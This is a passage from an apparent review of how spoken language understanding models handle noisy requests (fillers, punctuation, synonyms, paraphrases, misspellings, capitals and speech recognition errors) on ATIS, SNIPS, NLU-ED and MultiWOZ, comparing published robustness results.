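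### How a slot value can run on

SNIPS requests tend to end with a slot value. In *snips joint intent*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face with a tag for each word, the last word belongs to a slot value in 92 of the first 100 requests. Seven of the other eight end in "playlist", as in "add manuelita to my indiespensables playlist", and one ends in "music". Only one of the 100 begins with a slot value. These requests are not a random sample, but they cover all seven intents.

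A model trained on such requests can do well by giving a slot tag to whatever comes last. BERT's input format makes the last word easy to find because a special marker follows it, as Chen and colleagues describe. In SNIPS training data, that marker usually comes straight after a slot value. The Bi-Model has no such marker, but each of its networks also reads the utterance backwards, starting from the last word.

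Take "show me the painting called fool for love", one of the requests in the SNIPS copy, and add "if you can". The request has two slots, the type of work and its title. If the last slot ran on to the end, they would come out like this:

| | Type of work | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slots | painting | fool for love |
| Last slot runs on | painting | fool for love if you can |

The model still classifies the intent as a search for a creative work, so intent accuracy does not change. It gets one of the two slots right and the boundary of the other wrong, which gives a slot F1 of 0.5 and a frame accuracy of zero. Published results show the same pattern, with intent accuracy holding steady, slot F1 falling and frame accuracy falling further.

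The longer title is also plausible, since the 2002 film *Catch Me If You Can* ends in "if you can". A person recognises the phrase as a courtesy because people say it after all sorts of requests, but the training requests contain few such courtesies. The word "please" occurs three times in the 100 requests, always as the first word.

The bottom row of the table is a prediction, because the NATURE scores do not show which words a model mistagged. Other studies give examples of the error. In *PSSAT* (2022), a paper on slot filling under noise, the request "i 'd like a jamaican restaurant please ." becomes "find jamaican plz ." A baseline model tagged "jamaican plz" as the name of a restaurant, while the paper's own model correctly tagged "jamaican" alone as a type of food. Sengupta and colleagues saw the same kind of error in ATIS, where a request ended "to Pittsburgh ." and their BERT model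 tagged both "Pittsburgh" and the full stop as a city.

Errors of this kind are common but do not dominate under every kind of noise. *PSSAT* reports a manual check of 500 outputs on RADDLE, a benchmark whose noisy requests include shortened, lengthened and reworded ones. Of the baseline's 60 errors on requests with only one kind of noise, 12 concerned the location of a slot value and 23 the value itself.

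### A full stop does similar damage

If models rely on where a request ends, adding a full stop should cause about as many errors as adding a phrase, even though a full stop is never a plausible part of a city or a rating. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues tested this with a CheckList operator that removes a request's final punctuation mark if it has one and adds one if it does not. The table gives Stack-Propagation's intent accuracy, slot F1 and frame accuracy, in that order.

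| Test set | ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 / 95.7 / 86.2 | 98.3 / 95.0 / 87.9 | 85.1 / 74.0 / 67.8 |
| Filler at the end | 96.3 / 88.9 / 54.1 | 97.7 / 72.1 / 13.1 | 78.0 / 63.9 / 53.6 |
| Final punctuation changed | 96.6 / 85.2 / 42.8 | 97.7 / 71.7 / 20.4 | 26.3 / 55.4 / 16.7 |

On SNIPS the two edits have nearly the same effect, and intent accuracy is identical. On ATIS a single mark does more harm than a polite phrase. The Bi-Model behaves similarly, with frame accuracies of 40.7% on ATIS and 20.7% on SNIPS. These results suggest that the cause is the change to the end of the request rather than the meaning of the added words.

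NLU-ED is again an exception. Stack-Propagation's intent accuracy on it falls from 85.1% to 26.3%, and the Bi-Model's from 80.9% to 41.4%. Slot boundary errors cannot cause these drops, so something about how a request ends must also affect which of NLU-ED's many intents the models choose, though we cannot tell what it is from the scores.

Sengupta and colleagues found a similar loss on ATIS with a different model and punctuation added by hand. On their 243 punctuated requests, intent accuracy stayed at 98.9%, but slot F1 was 87.8, 8.6 points lower than on the same requests without punctuation. Stack-Propagation lost 10.5 points when a program added the punctuation.

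Sengupta and colleagues describe a second error besides the one with the full stop after "Pittsburgh". In a request containing "from Columbus, Ohio to", the model missed both the city and the state. So an unfamiliar mark next to a slot value can make the model drop the value as well as stretch it.

Their training experiments suggest that the models lacked examples. When they added punctuated copies to the ATIS training set, slot F1 on the punctuated test rose from 87.8 to 93.5. Adding paraphrases raised it to 93.1, because the program that made them by translating requests into Chinese and back often inserted punctuation. Training on abbreviations, capitals, misspellings, altered word forms or synonyms left the score between 85.7 and 89.5.

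Sengupta and colleagues did not test punctuation changes on SNIPS. They explain that some of its training and test requests already contain punctuation, so an extra mark would not count as noise. This seems to conflict with a frame accuracy of 20.4% after a change of punctuation on SNIPS. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different copies of the dataset. Sengupta and colleagues describe SNIPS as having ordinary capitals and punctuation, but the 100 requests in *snips joint intent* are in lower case and none ends in a punctuation mark. The SNIPS examples in the NATURE paper are also in lower case.

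If that is right, the sharp drop on SNIPS comes partly from how the data was cleaned, and a designer could avoid it by stripping the final punctuation mark before the text reaches the model. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues mention that a similar step could remove fillers, but that would be riskier, because a filter that deletes "if you can" would also cut the end off a request for *Catch Me If You Can*.

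### Titles are not the whole story

The error in the painting example looks reasonable because a title can contain almost any words. But fewer than half of the 100 SNIPS requests end in a title, an artist, a playlist name or a named venue. The others end in things like a rating, a state, a time or a music service. The flexibility of titles can't explain the error in "Rate this album a 1 if you can", since "1 if you can" is not a possible rating.

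The models seem to have a general tendency to treat the end of a request as part of a slot, whatever words appear there. With closing fillers, frame accuracy fell to 13.1%. If the fillers caused errors only after open-ended names, more than half of the requests would have been unaffected, and accuracy would have stayed near 50%. Most of the requests that end in numbers, states and the like must therefore have gone wrong as well.

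The scores also show that the errors cannot all be stretched slots. The 100 requests contain 257 slots, or 2.57 each. If every slot error on the SNIPS test were a wrong boundary or a wrong type, a slot F1 of 72.1 would mean about 0.72 wrong slots per request (2.57 × 0.279). Even if each error fell on a different request, 28% of requests would still have all their slots right. Allowing for a few wrong intents, frame accuracy would then be at least about 26%.

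It was half that, so some of the errors must be extra or missed slots, which each lower F1 less than a wrong boundary does. One mixture that reproduces both scores has 65 wrong boundaries and 20 extra slots per 100 requests. Other mixtures would fit too, especially ones with missed slots, so the exact proportions are unknown. As an example of an extra slot, the model might end the rating correctly at "1" and then label "if you can" as a separate slot.

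### Fillers at the start and in the middle

A filler at the start of a request does little harm on ATIS, perhaps because ATIS consists of transcribed speech, which has looser openings than the requests that crowd workers type. On SNIPS, one lowers the score by 33 points, even though nearly all SNIPS requests begin with carrier words.

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues read the filler results as a sign that the models depend on word position, but position can't be the only factor. In about two thirds of the 100 SNIPS requests, the first word is a command such as "add" or "play", so the opening operator and the before-the-verb operator both put their filler in front of it. Yet the opening fillers lower Stack-Propagation's score by 33.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the before-the-verb fillers.

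Much of that gap probably comes from the phrases themselves. The list of openers includes "now", which the before-the-verb operator never inserts. In the 100 requests, "now" occurs twice, both times as the last word of a time value ("three months from now"). A model trained on such data may learn to tag "now" as a time wherever it appears. The published scores pool the openers, so they don't show which one does the most harm.

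A filler after the verb is often next to a slot value. When "find fish story" becomes "find like fish story", the model may label the film title as "Like Fish Story" instead of "Fish Story". With these fillers, Stack-Propagation's frame accuracy falls to 57.1% on SNIPS but only to 80.3% on ATIS, where a city or date seldom follows the verb directly.

Some errors appear far from the filler. Stack-Propagation correctly handled "listen to dragon ball: music collection", which SNIPS labels as a search for a creative work with a single long title. When the operator put "like" in front, the model switched the intent to playing music and split the title into an artist, "dragon ball", and an album, "collection". Playing music is a sensible response to a request that starts "listen to", so the error is less serious than it looks, but the example still shows that one word added at the front can change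 the tags of later words.

The same thing happened in a hidden Markov model, a type of statistical model used in this field before neural networks. *Effective weakly supervised semantic frame induction using expression sharing* (2019) describes one trained on spoken Dutch commands for a card game. With 150 training utterances, it often mistagged interjections such as "uh" and "ja", and the errors sometimes spread to other words. In some cases the interjection had not appeared in training, and the system replaced it with a similar word that had. Ignoring the unknown word would have prevented the error.

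### Are the closing phrases really fillers?

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues list the closing phrases "if you please", "please and thank you", "if you can", "right now", "right away" and "would you mind ?". Most of these are courtesies and none is a hesitation like "uh" or "um", so the test is more relevant to polite users than to hesitant ones.

Two of the added phrases can also be real time values, "right now" in a weather request and "right away" in a restaurant booking, and the test then counts a correct tag as an error. "Would you mind ?" is an unfinished question that few people would add to a command, and because it includes a question mark, it tests punctuation as well as wording.

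This ambiguity explains little of the 75-point fall on SNIPS. Only 20 of the 100 sampled requests concern weather or restaurants, and none of the others has a time slot. If the operator used its six phrases equally often, "right now" and "right away" would be ambiguous in about 7% of requests.

A harsher test is to exclude all three doubtful phrases, which would remove half of the edited requests. Stack-Propagation got 13.1% of all the edited requests right. Even if all of those were in the remaining half, its frame accuracy on the three plain courtesies would be 26.2%, still 62 points below its clean score. The Bi-Model's accuracy would be at most 11.8%, against a clean score of 76.6%.

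The ATIS result is less certain because flight requests are full of dates and times, and "right now" could be a real detail in many of them. Without that phrase, Stack-Propagation's accuracy would be at most 64.9%, a fall of at least 21 points. Without "right away" as well, the guaranteed fall shrinks to 5 points. Without all three phrases, no fall is guaranteed, because 86.2% on the courtesies and 22.0% on the three phrases would also average 54.1%.

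Such an extreme split is unlikely. The punctuation results show that meaningless additions also break slot filling on ATIS, and the ATIS model had the same difficulty with a full stop after "Pittsburgh". But the size of the drop on ATIS, and of the smaller drop on NLU-ED, will remain uncertain until someone scores each phrase separately.

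## What happens when a word is swapped for a synonym or the request is reworded?

Replacing words outside the slots can hurt intent detection more than slot filling, whereas adding a filler mostly hurts slot filling. When Amazon's trained staff swapped words for synonyms in ATIS requests, the BERT joint model that Sengupta and colleagues tested lost 19.8 points of intent accuracy but only 2.8 points of slot F1. Paraphrasing the requests lowered both scores by almost the same amounts as the synonyms did. On SNIPS, neither kind of edit made much difference.

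| Dataset and edit | Requests | Intent accuracy after edit | Drop in points | Slot F1 after edit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, synonyms | 225 | 76.8 | 19.8 | 91.0 | 2.8 |
| ATIS, paraphrases | 217 | 77.8 | 18.6 | 89.8 | 3.0 |
| ATIS, word forms | 115 | 97.4 | 1.1 or less | 94.7 | 1.1 or less |
| SNIPS, synonyms | 201 | 98.5 | negligible | 96.3 | negligible |
| SNIPS, paraphrases | 197 | 98.5 | 0.2 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
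| SNIPS, word forms | 101 | 98.0 | 1.1 or less | 96.5 | 1.1 or less |

Each drop is the difference in score between the clean requests and their edited versions. Slot filling probably held up because the staff edited only the carrier phrase. The cities and dates the model had to find were still there, usually with "from", "to" or "on" in front of them.

An intent accuracy of 77% is about what a program that always answered "flight" would get on the full dataset, though the share of flight requests in the edited sets may differ.

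### "Flight" and "plane"

Sengupta and colleagues found that the model associated the word "flight" with the flight intent, "fare" with the airfare intent and "plane" with the aircraft intent, which covers questions about the type of aircraft. When an editor changed "flights" to "planes", the model's prediction changed from flight to aircraft.

A person would read "show me planes from Boston to Denver" as a request for flights, because it names two cities to travel between. But in the ATIS training data, requests with the word "plane" have the aircraft label, so a model trained on it gives that word more weight than the rest of the sentence. BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia and books might be expected to help, since "plane" and "flight" occur in similar contexts there, but training on ATIS works against this by rewarding the model for telling the two words apart.

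Some of these swaps may change the meaning of the request. For example, "Which planes fly from Boston to Denver" could be a question about aircraft rather than flights, and a model that treated it as one would unfairly be marked wrong.

Sengupta and colleagues conjecture that the model overfitted to the carrier phrases of ATIS, which contain about half as many distinct words as those of SNIPS (430 against 842). If nearly everyone in the training data says "flight", a model can identify flight requests from that word alone, without learning what else marks them.

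The similarity of the intents may matter as much as the vocabulary. All the ATIS intents concern air travel, so requests about flights, fares, airlines and aircraft differ by a word or two. The seven SNIPS intents are mostly far apart, so a user who says "put on" instead of "play" still sounds nothing like someone asking about the weather. Because the datasets differ in both vocabulary and intent similarity, comparing them cannot show which difference makes ATIS fragile.

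For paraphrases, Sengupta and colleagues offer a further reason, that the editors changed the ATIS requests more than the SNIPS requests. They measured this with BLEU, which scores the overlap between the word sequences of two texts, with 1 meaning identical texts. The paraphrases scored 0.42 on ATIS and 0.54 on SNIPS.

Their other BLEU scores count against this explanation. The SNIPS paraphrases (0.54) are further from their originals than the ATIS synonym edits (0.64), yet they lowered intent accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 19.8 for the synonyms. Changes of word form on ATIS, such as "start booking a flight" for "book a flight", also altered more text (0.59) than the synonyms did, and the drop was at most 1.1 points. The amount of text changed seems to matter less than whether the edit removes the word the model relies on, and "start booking a flight" still contains "flight".

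### Other evidence that ATIS is narrow

In *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, Niu and Penn (2019) wrote a grammar for ATIS by hand that reached a slot F1 of 95.8 on their evaluation set, close to the 96.1 that BERT models reach on the usual test. Hand-written rules can only do this well if people phrase their requests in a limited number of ways. Niu and Penn blame the dataset's "lack of variety" and argue that neural models should play a different role on ATIS. They also found labelling errors in 46 of the 893 test requests. However, their grammar fills slots, while the synonym edits mostly hurt intent detection.

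*Robust Spoken Language Understanding via Paraphrasing* (Ray, Shen and Jin, 2018) had already measured how rewording affects intent detection. Ray and colleagues recombined parts of ATIS requests into longer, more complicated requests, had linguists remove the incorrect ones, and tested models on 1,000 of those that remained. One starts "show me trip that leaves tuesday on american airline" and then names two cities and a time of day. The table gives intent accuracy for a recurrent neural network and for RASA, an open-source chatbot toolkit with a simpler classifier, as the number of training requests grows.

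| Training requests | Neural network, ATIS test | Neural network, recombined requests | RASA, ATIS test | RASA, recombined requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| 1,500 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 86.8 | 83.2 |
| 2,500 | 94.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 83.6 |
| 3,500 | 96.1 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 84.3 |

With seven times as much training data, the neural network gained eight points on the ATIS test but only two on the recombined requests. Most of the gain was therefore limited to requests phrased like the training data. With 3,500 training requests, RASA scored almost eight points lower than the neural network on the ATIS test but slightly higher on the recombined requests, so a designer who relied on the standard ATIS test would have picked the model that did worse on unfamiliar wording.

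Recombining requests also made them longer and sometimes ungrammatical, so the 13-point gap between the two tests reflects both new wording and harder requests. Sengupta and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the same requests before and after editing.

### What 200 requests can show

An accuracy of 76.8% on 225 requests has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so chance in which requests were sampled cannot explain the 19.8-point drop, but it could easily explain the one-point gap between synonyms and paraphrases. On SNIPS, 98.5% accuracy on 201 requests means about three errors. A test of this size can rule out a large drop on SNIPS but could miss a real one of two or three points.

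Those margins assume that each request is a separate piece of evidence, but an earlier paper by the same team suggests that this assumption is too generous. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) tested a BERT joint model of the same design. Its edited sets match the later ones in BLEU score and in the number of requests, intents, slot types and slot values, so they very probably contain the same requests. Yet the intent accuracies on ATIS are quite different in the two papers.

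| Edit to ATIS | Krone and colleagues: clean | Edited | Drop | Sengupta and colleagues: edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 96.9 | 57.6 | 39.3 | 76.8 | 19.8 |
| Paraphrases | 97.1 | 90.9 | 6.2 | 77.8 | 18.6 |

The two versions differ by 19 points for synonyms, or about 43 of the 225 requests. Both papers average three training runs, and the later one does not explain the change.

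Part of the explanation may be that errors on ATIS come in groups. If the editors changed "flight" to "plane" in dozens of requests, the results on all of them depend on a single learned association, and a small difference in training can flip them together. A set of 225 requests then provides far fewer than 225 independent tests. Grouped errors can't explain everything, because slot F1 on the clean versions of the synonym requests also rose, from 89.0 to about 93.8. The team may have corrected some labels or changed the training or scoring between the two papers.

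In both versions, replacing words with synonyms lowers a BERT model's intent accuracy by at least about 20 points on ATIS and hardly at all on SNIPS. The versions disagree on whether rewording a whole request is as harmful as replacing a word, and the data are not enough to settle the question.

### Changing only the form of a word

Sengupta and colleagues also asked the staff for morphological variants, in which a word keeps its stem but changes its form. Intent accuracy and slot F1 moved by at most 1.1 points on either dataset. With 115 ATIS and 101 SNIPS requests, one point is about one request.

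The earlier paper, by Krone and colleagues, reports one exception, in which changes of word form lower slot F1 on SNIPS from 95.8 to 85.2. The low score is probably a copying mistake, because the paper gives the same two figures for abbreviations on SNIPS, and the later paper gives 96.5 for word forms. The earlier paper also breaks down the model's errors behind the low score into 30% invented slots, 35% slots of the wrong type and 35% missed slots, so the mistake may have happened before the team analysed the errors.

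Changing a word's form can still cause errors when a program does it. NATURE's verb operator sometimes replaces a verb with another form of the same verb, and in one case it turned "play some sixties music" into "plays some sixties music". Stack-Propagation still found the year but also tagged "plays" as an album. Few people would start a command with "plays". The staff at Amazon, by contrast, skipped requests that they could not change naturally.

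### Rewording by machine

Two studies from before 2021 used programs to reword requests and reached very different scores, mainly because they chose their paraphrases differently.

In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Mohit Einolghozati and colleagues at Facebook (2019) studied requests about alarms and the weather. Their model handled "When is dusk" correctly but got "When is the sunset" wrong. To find more such cases, they translated test requests into Czech or Spanish and back, and used a network that reconstructs a sentence from a slightly corrupted internal representation. "Pause my current alarm" became "suspend my current alarm", and "are the roads icy" became "are there icy roads". The model's frame accuracy fell from 87.1% on the clean test set to an average of 29.2% on the reworded sets.

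The second figure is a poor measure of how often rewording causes an error. To save labelling effort, Einolghozati and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that changed the model's predicted intent. People then relabelled these paraphrases and removed the meaningless and ambiguous ones. Even a model that failed on one paraphrase in a hundred would score badly on a set made up of its failures.

Every paraphrase in these sets had made the model predict a different intent, yet according to the fresh labels, the model got 29% of them entirely right, including the new intent. Einolghozati and colleagues observed that paraphrases rarely corrected an earlier mistake, so in most of these cases the paraphrasing program must have changed the meaning, as when "cancel the alarm" becomes "pause the alarm".

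*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the LAUG toolkit and applies it to MultiWOZ, a large collection of written conversations about things like trains, hotels and restaurants. One of LAUG's methods has a language model write a new sentence from the intent and slots of the original, then restores any slot values the model garbled. The paraphrases were not selected for causing failures. They changed 74% of the words. People checked 1,000 of them and accepted the labels of 97.7%.

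A BERT model's F1 for intents and slots together fell from 93.4 to 88.5 on the paraphrases, a modest drop given that they replace three quarters of the words. MultiWOZ has 8,438 training conversations, which give a model far more wordings to learn from than ATIS does. The model also takes the two previous turns of the conversation as input, and these can make up for an unfamiliar phrase.

The LAUG study then tested the model on real people. Users spoke 240 requests in their own words, and a speech recogniser transcribed the recordings. F1 dropped to 65.2. A manual check of BERT's 48 errors attributed 21 to the variety of people's wording, 14 to the characteristics of speech and 12 to noise, with some errors counted more than once. The paraphrasing program had apparently produced less varied wording than real users do.

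### Swaps by word class

Each of NATURE's synonym operators targets one class of word, so comparing their effects can help identify which words the models depend on. The table shows frame accuracy, in percent, after one replacement in every test request.

| Word class targeted | Stack-Propagation: ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED | Bi-Model: ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 84.7 | 76.6 | 61.7 |
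| Stop word | 76.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 72.7 | 56.4 | 52.7 |
| Verb | 63.6 | 66.7 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| Verb, noun, adjective or adverb | 54.4 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 49.1 |
| Adjective | 42.4 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| Adverb | 43.9 | 41.9 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 29.0 | 40.3 |

Swapping stop words lowers scores the least, probably because many of them, such as "a" or "me", carry no information about the request. On ATIS, Stack-Propagation loses 23 points when verbs are swapped, 44 when adjectives are, and 42 when adverbs are. This order is surprising because a verb like "play" or "book" often determines what a SNIPS request is for, while hardly any request depends on an adverb.

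Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues explain the order by noting that the datasets contain far fewer different adjectives and adverbs than nouns and verbs. They infer that the models have learned to use particular adjectives and adverbs as clues, so replacing one removes a clue.

Pretraining on general English text gave little protection against word swaps. Stack-Propagation starts from BERT, which has this pretraining, while the Bi-Model is trained only on the requests in the training data. Averaged over the three datasets, swapping adjectives lowered Stack-Propagation's score by 35.9 points and the Bi-Model's by 37.2, and swapping adverbs lowered them by 36.9 and 38.4. Pretraining should help more than this with synonyms, unless most of the replacements aren't synonyms.

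### What did the adjective and adverb operators replace?

When a request has no word of the targeted class, NATURE replaces a noun instead. This probably affects many requests, because short commands often contain no adjective and even more often no adverb. If so, the adjective and adverb scores largely measure the effect of automatically replacing a noun. This is an inference from the method, because the published scores do not separate the requests where the rule applied.

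In the published examples, word replacements change slot values. In "add prior to sxsw fresh playlist", "prior" replaced "tune" and kept its music item label. Another SNIPS request, "find a tv series called armageddon summer", has neither an adverb nor an obvious adjective. The adverb operator changed it to "find a another series called armageddon summer", altering the type of work, and the adjective operator changed it to "find a tv series called last summer", altering the title. Even when the operator finds a real adjective, the word may be part of a name, as when "sxsw fresh" becomes "sxsw cool".

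A model can tag "last summer" correctly, because it is a plausible title. It is unlikely to tag "prior" correctly, because neither the word nor its position suggests a piece of music. Leaving "prior" untagged would be reasonable, but NATURE would count the whole request as wrong.

The intent and slot scores support the same explanation. On SNIPS, adjective and verb swaps lower Stack-Propagation's intent accuracy by nearly the same amount (2.9 and 3.2 points), but adjective swaps lower slot F1 by 16.8 points and verb swaps by only 6.6. Edits inside slot values would produce this difference. On NLU-ED, adverb swaps also lower intent accuracy by 19.5 points, against 10.9 for verb swaps. Requests to a home robot often name their topic with a noun such as "alarm" or "email", so overwriting nouns would lower intent accuracy there too.

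Noun replacement doesn't fully explain the harm done by the adjective and adverb operators, because the operator that chooses among all four word classes also replaces nouns and does less harm. When the program found no adjective or adverb to replace, it seems to have replaced a noun but still chosen an adjective or adverb as the new word. For example, "tune" became "prior", "tv" became "another" and "armageddon" became "last". Three examples can't prove this, but if it is right, the adjective and adverb sets would contain more broken sentences than the others.

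Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues report another observation that is hard to reconcile with their own inference. They applied LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to some of Stack-Propagation's errors on SNIPS. The model put the most weight on verbs, nouns, some stop words and words at either end of the request. It usually gave a replacement word little weight unless that word had replaced a noun. This evidence comes from inspecting a handful of heat maps, and the original word may have mattered even where its replacement got little weight. Still, it suggests that nouns are a more likely source of the problem than adjectives.

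The models probably do use some adjectives as clues, and reasonably so, because "cheapest" and "nonstop" are slot values in ATIS. Replacing "cheapest" with another adjective removes part of what the user asked for, so a model whose answer changes is not relying on a surface pattern. Properly testing whether models rely on surface patterns would require separately scoring the requests that have a real adjective or adverb in the carrier phrase.

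### Why the two studies disagree about SNIPS

Sengupta and colleagues found that synonyms had almost no effect on SNIPS, while NATURE's swaps lowered Stack-Propagation's scores by 14 to 46 points on the same dataset. The models are similar enough that the difference must come mostly from the tests.

The studies use different scores. Sengupta and colleagues report intent accuracy and slot F1 separately, while NATURE's most striking figures are frame accuracies. The SNIPS paraphrases lowered slot F1 by 1.9 points. A sample of 100 SNIPS requests averaged 2.57 slots each, and at that rate the drop could mean a loss of about five points of frame accuracy if every error were a wrong boundary in a different request, or about ten if the errors were missed or extra slots, which lower F1 less. In NATURE, verb swaps lowered frame accuracy by 21 points and adverb swaps by 46, so the choice of score explains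 only part of the gap.

The rest of the difference comes from how the researchers made the edits. Amazon's staff wrote natural replacements, left slot values alone and skipped requests they could not change. NATURE changed every request, used replacements predicted by BERT and often altered slot values. Some of its verb swaps also changed the intent, as when "add tune" became "play tune".

The word edits in LAUG help to separate the effect of clumsy wording from that of damaged slot values, because they never change a slot value. They include synonyms, random insertions, deletions and swapped word order, and they often produce worse English than NATURE's edits do, such as "I wishing to go to Cambridge". A separate operation replaces slot values with others of the same type and updates the labels to match. Together, all these changes lowered BERT's F1 on MultiWOZ by only 2.4 points, and leaving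 out the synonyms recovered about half a point.

The comparison is loose because synonym replacement was only one of five operations, so each affected only some of the requests. But it suggests that clumsy wording does much less harm than overwriting the slot values a model is supposed to find. Rerunning NATURE's operators on SNIPS with the slot values protected would show how much of the 46-point drop remains.

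## What happens with misheard words, typing errors, self-corrections and dialect?

Unlike synonyms, errors in speech and typing may not fit the sentence. They include words that sound like the intended ones, misspellings that are not real words, and city names that the speaker corrects a moment later. After most of these errors, the models still identify the intent but get many of the slots wrong.

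### Words that sound alike

NATURE's speako operator replaces one random word in each request with a common word that sounds similar. The table gives Stack-Propagation's intent accuracy, slot F1 and frame accuracy, in that order. For the last row, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues changed the same requests with a CheckList operator that swaps neighbouring letters at random.

| Edit | ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED |
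|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 / 95.7 / 86.2 | 98.3 / 95.0 / 87.9 | 85.1 / 74.0 / 67.8 |
| Speako | 92.7 / 92.9 / 72.5 | 94.6 / 77.9 / 45.3 | 74.2 / 69.5 / 57.6 |
| Letters swapped | 92.2 / 85.1 / 51.0 | 95.4 / 78.3 / 51.7 | 70.8 / 57.1 / 46.9 |

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues take the speako scores to show that the models cope well by using the rest of the sentence. This is a fair reading of intent accuracy on ATIS and SNIPS, which stays above 92%, but it is hard to reconcile with frame accuracy on SNIPS, which falls from 87.9% to 45.3%. The Bi-Model gets only 33.6% of the SNIPS requests entirely right. Averaged over the three datasets, a speako harms Stack-Propagation more than swapping a verb does.

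Performance drops most on SNIPS, probably because so many of its words belong to slot values. The sample of 100 SNIPS requests had 257 slots, and a request is about nine words long, so more than a quarter of the words begin a slot value and others continue one. A random replacement will often change a word in a slot value. When "tune" becomes "tua", for instance, the correct tag is still music item, but the word looks more like a name.

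A speako (misheard word) in the carrier phrase can change the predicted intent. When "play party anthems" became "ploy party anthems", Stack-Propagation's prediction changed from playing music to searching for a creative work. A listener would recover "play" because the two words sound alike. The model receives only text, in which "ploy" and "play" are separate vocabulary entries and nothing shows that one could be a mishearing of the other.

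Swapped letters hurt much more than speakos (misheard words) on ATIS, even though a person can usually see the intended word at once. Swapping two letters usually produces a string the model has never seen, whereas a speako is always a common word.

### Misspellings, capitals and abbreviations

BERT splits misspelled words and words in capitals into fragments, as it does rare words. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a misspelled "what" that becomes "wa" and "t". "WOULD" becomes "W", "O", "U" and "LD". BERT learned how people use "would" from books and Wikipedia, but had little chance to learn what those four fragments mean in a row.

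The table shows how their BERT joint model did on misspelled, capitalised and abbreviated requests. The clean scores in the top row and the misspelled and capitalised scores cover the full test sets, but the abbreviated sets contain only about 100 requests each.

| Edit | ATIS: intent | ATIS: slot F1 | SNIPS: intent | SNIPS: slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 95.6 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
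| Capitals | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |

The misspelled sets have errors in 15% of words, so a typical request contains one or two. Intent accuracy hardly changes, probably because the model can still use the correctly spelled words. Sengupta and colleagues report a largest loss of 0.2 points, but their results table shows a loss of about 1.5 points on ATIS.

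Slot F1 falls by 5.1 points on SNIPS and by a reported 8.6 on ATIS. Each tag depends on the word's first fragment, so breaking up a word directly affects its tag. The model mislabelled misspelled times of day, such as "nite", more often than misspelled day names, such as "suntday". Most of the misspellings were in the carrier phrase, so some of the slot errors probably came from misspelled words next to a slot value.

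In a capitalised request nearly every word breaks up, so the model has almost no intact words to work from and does little better than guessing. Its intent accuracy of 72.2% on ATIS is about what a program that always answered "flight" would get. SNIPS has seven roughly equally common intents, so guessing would score about 14%. Sengupta and colleagues used the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from small letters. A designer could avoid the problem by lower-casing both the training text and the incoming requests, but would lose the clues that capitals give about names.

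Abbreviations lowered intent accuracy on ATIS by 12.3 points compared with the same requests written out in full, but by only 0.7 on SNIPS. The researchers noticed that the ATIS abbreviations were often travel terms, such as "tix" for "tickets", while those in SNIPS were general ones, such as "@" for "at", which probably appeared in BERT's pretraining data.

Abbreviations also lowered slot F1 on ATIS far more than synonyms did (16.5 points against 2.8), although the editors left the slot values unchanged in both cases. The reason may be that abbreviations can replace the words that mark a slot's role. In the paper's example, "book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC", "2" replaces "to", which marks NYC as the destination, whereas a synonym for "book" would leave "from" and "to" in place.

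### Sending requests through a speech recogniser

The LAUG toolkit, by Liu and colleagues, includes speech recognition errors alongside its word edits and paraphrases. A text-to-speech program reads each request aloud, and a speech recogniser called DeepSpeech2 turns the audio back into text. "Leicester" becomes "lester", and "for 3 people" becomes "free people". "13:45" becomes "thirteen forty five", which is not a mishearing, but times in MultiWOZ are in digits, so a model trained on it has had few examples of times written as words.

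The labels have to match the changed text. For each slot value, a program finds the most similar string in the new text and makes that the correct answer, so the correct departure city becomes "lester". The test therefore measures whether a model can locate a misheard value, which is easier than working out which city the user meant. If the program finds nothing similar enough, it discards the value and its label, so the model isn't penalised for missing that value.

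Annotators checked 1,000 edited requests for each LAUG method. For the speech recognition method, they judged whether the text sounded like the original, not whether a reader could still understand it. The table shows how they judged the labels, how much each method changed the text, and how much BERT's combined F1 for intents and slots fell. Frames has 1,095 training conversations, about an eighth as many as MultiWOZ.

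| LAUG method | Words changed | Slot values changed | Labels accepted | BERT's drop, MultiWOZ | BERT's drop, Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 16.0% | 36.3% | 97.0% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrases | 74.4% | 13.3% | 97.7% | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Speech recognition | 14.5% | 40.8% | 96.7% | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Disfluencies | 30.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 7.4 | 8.5 |

Speech recognition errors do the most harm even though they change the fewest words, but on Frames disfluencies are equally harmful. The word edits change nearly as many slot values as the recogniser does, but they replace one valid value with another, such as "Cambridge" with "Liverpool". BERT handles an unfamiliar city in a familiar sentence well, but does much worse with a value that no longer looks like a city or a time.

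Speech recognition also caused the largest drops on MultiWOZ for the other four models that Liu and colleagues tested, from 10.8 points for GPT-2, an early language model, to 19.9 for CopyNet, a network without pretraining. Speech recognition turned one request into "I'm leaving from lester and should arrive in Cambridge by thirteen forty five". BERT found all three details, and GPT-2 missed "lester". MILU, a recurrent network without pretraining, found only Cambridge, and CopyNet gave the destination as "cambridge forty".

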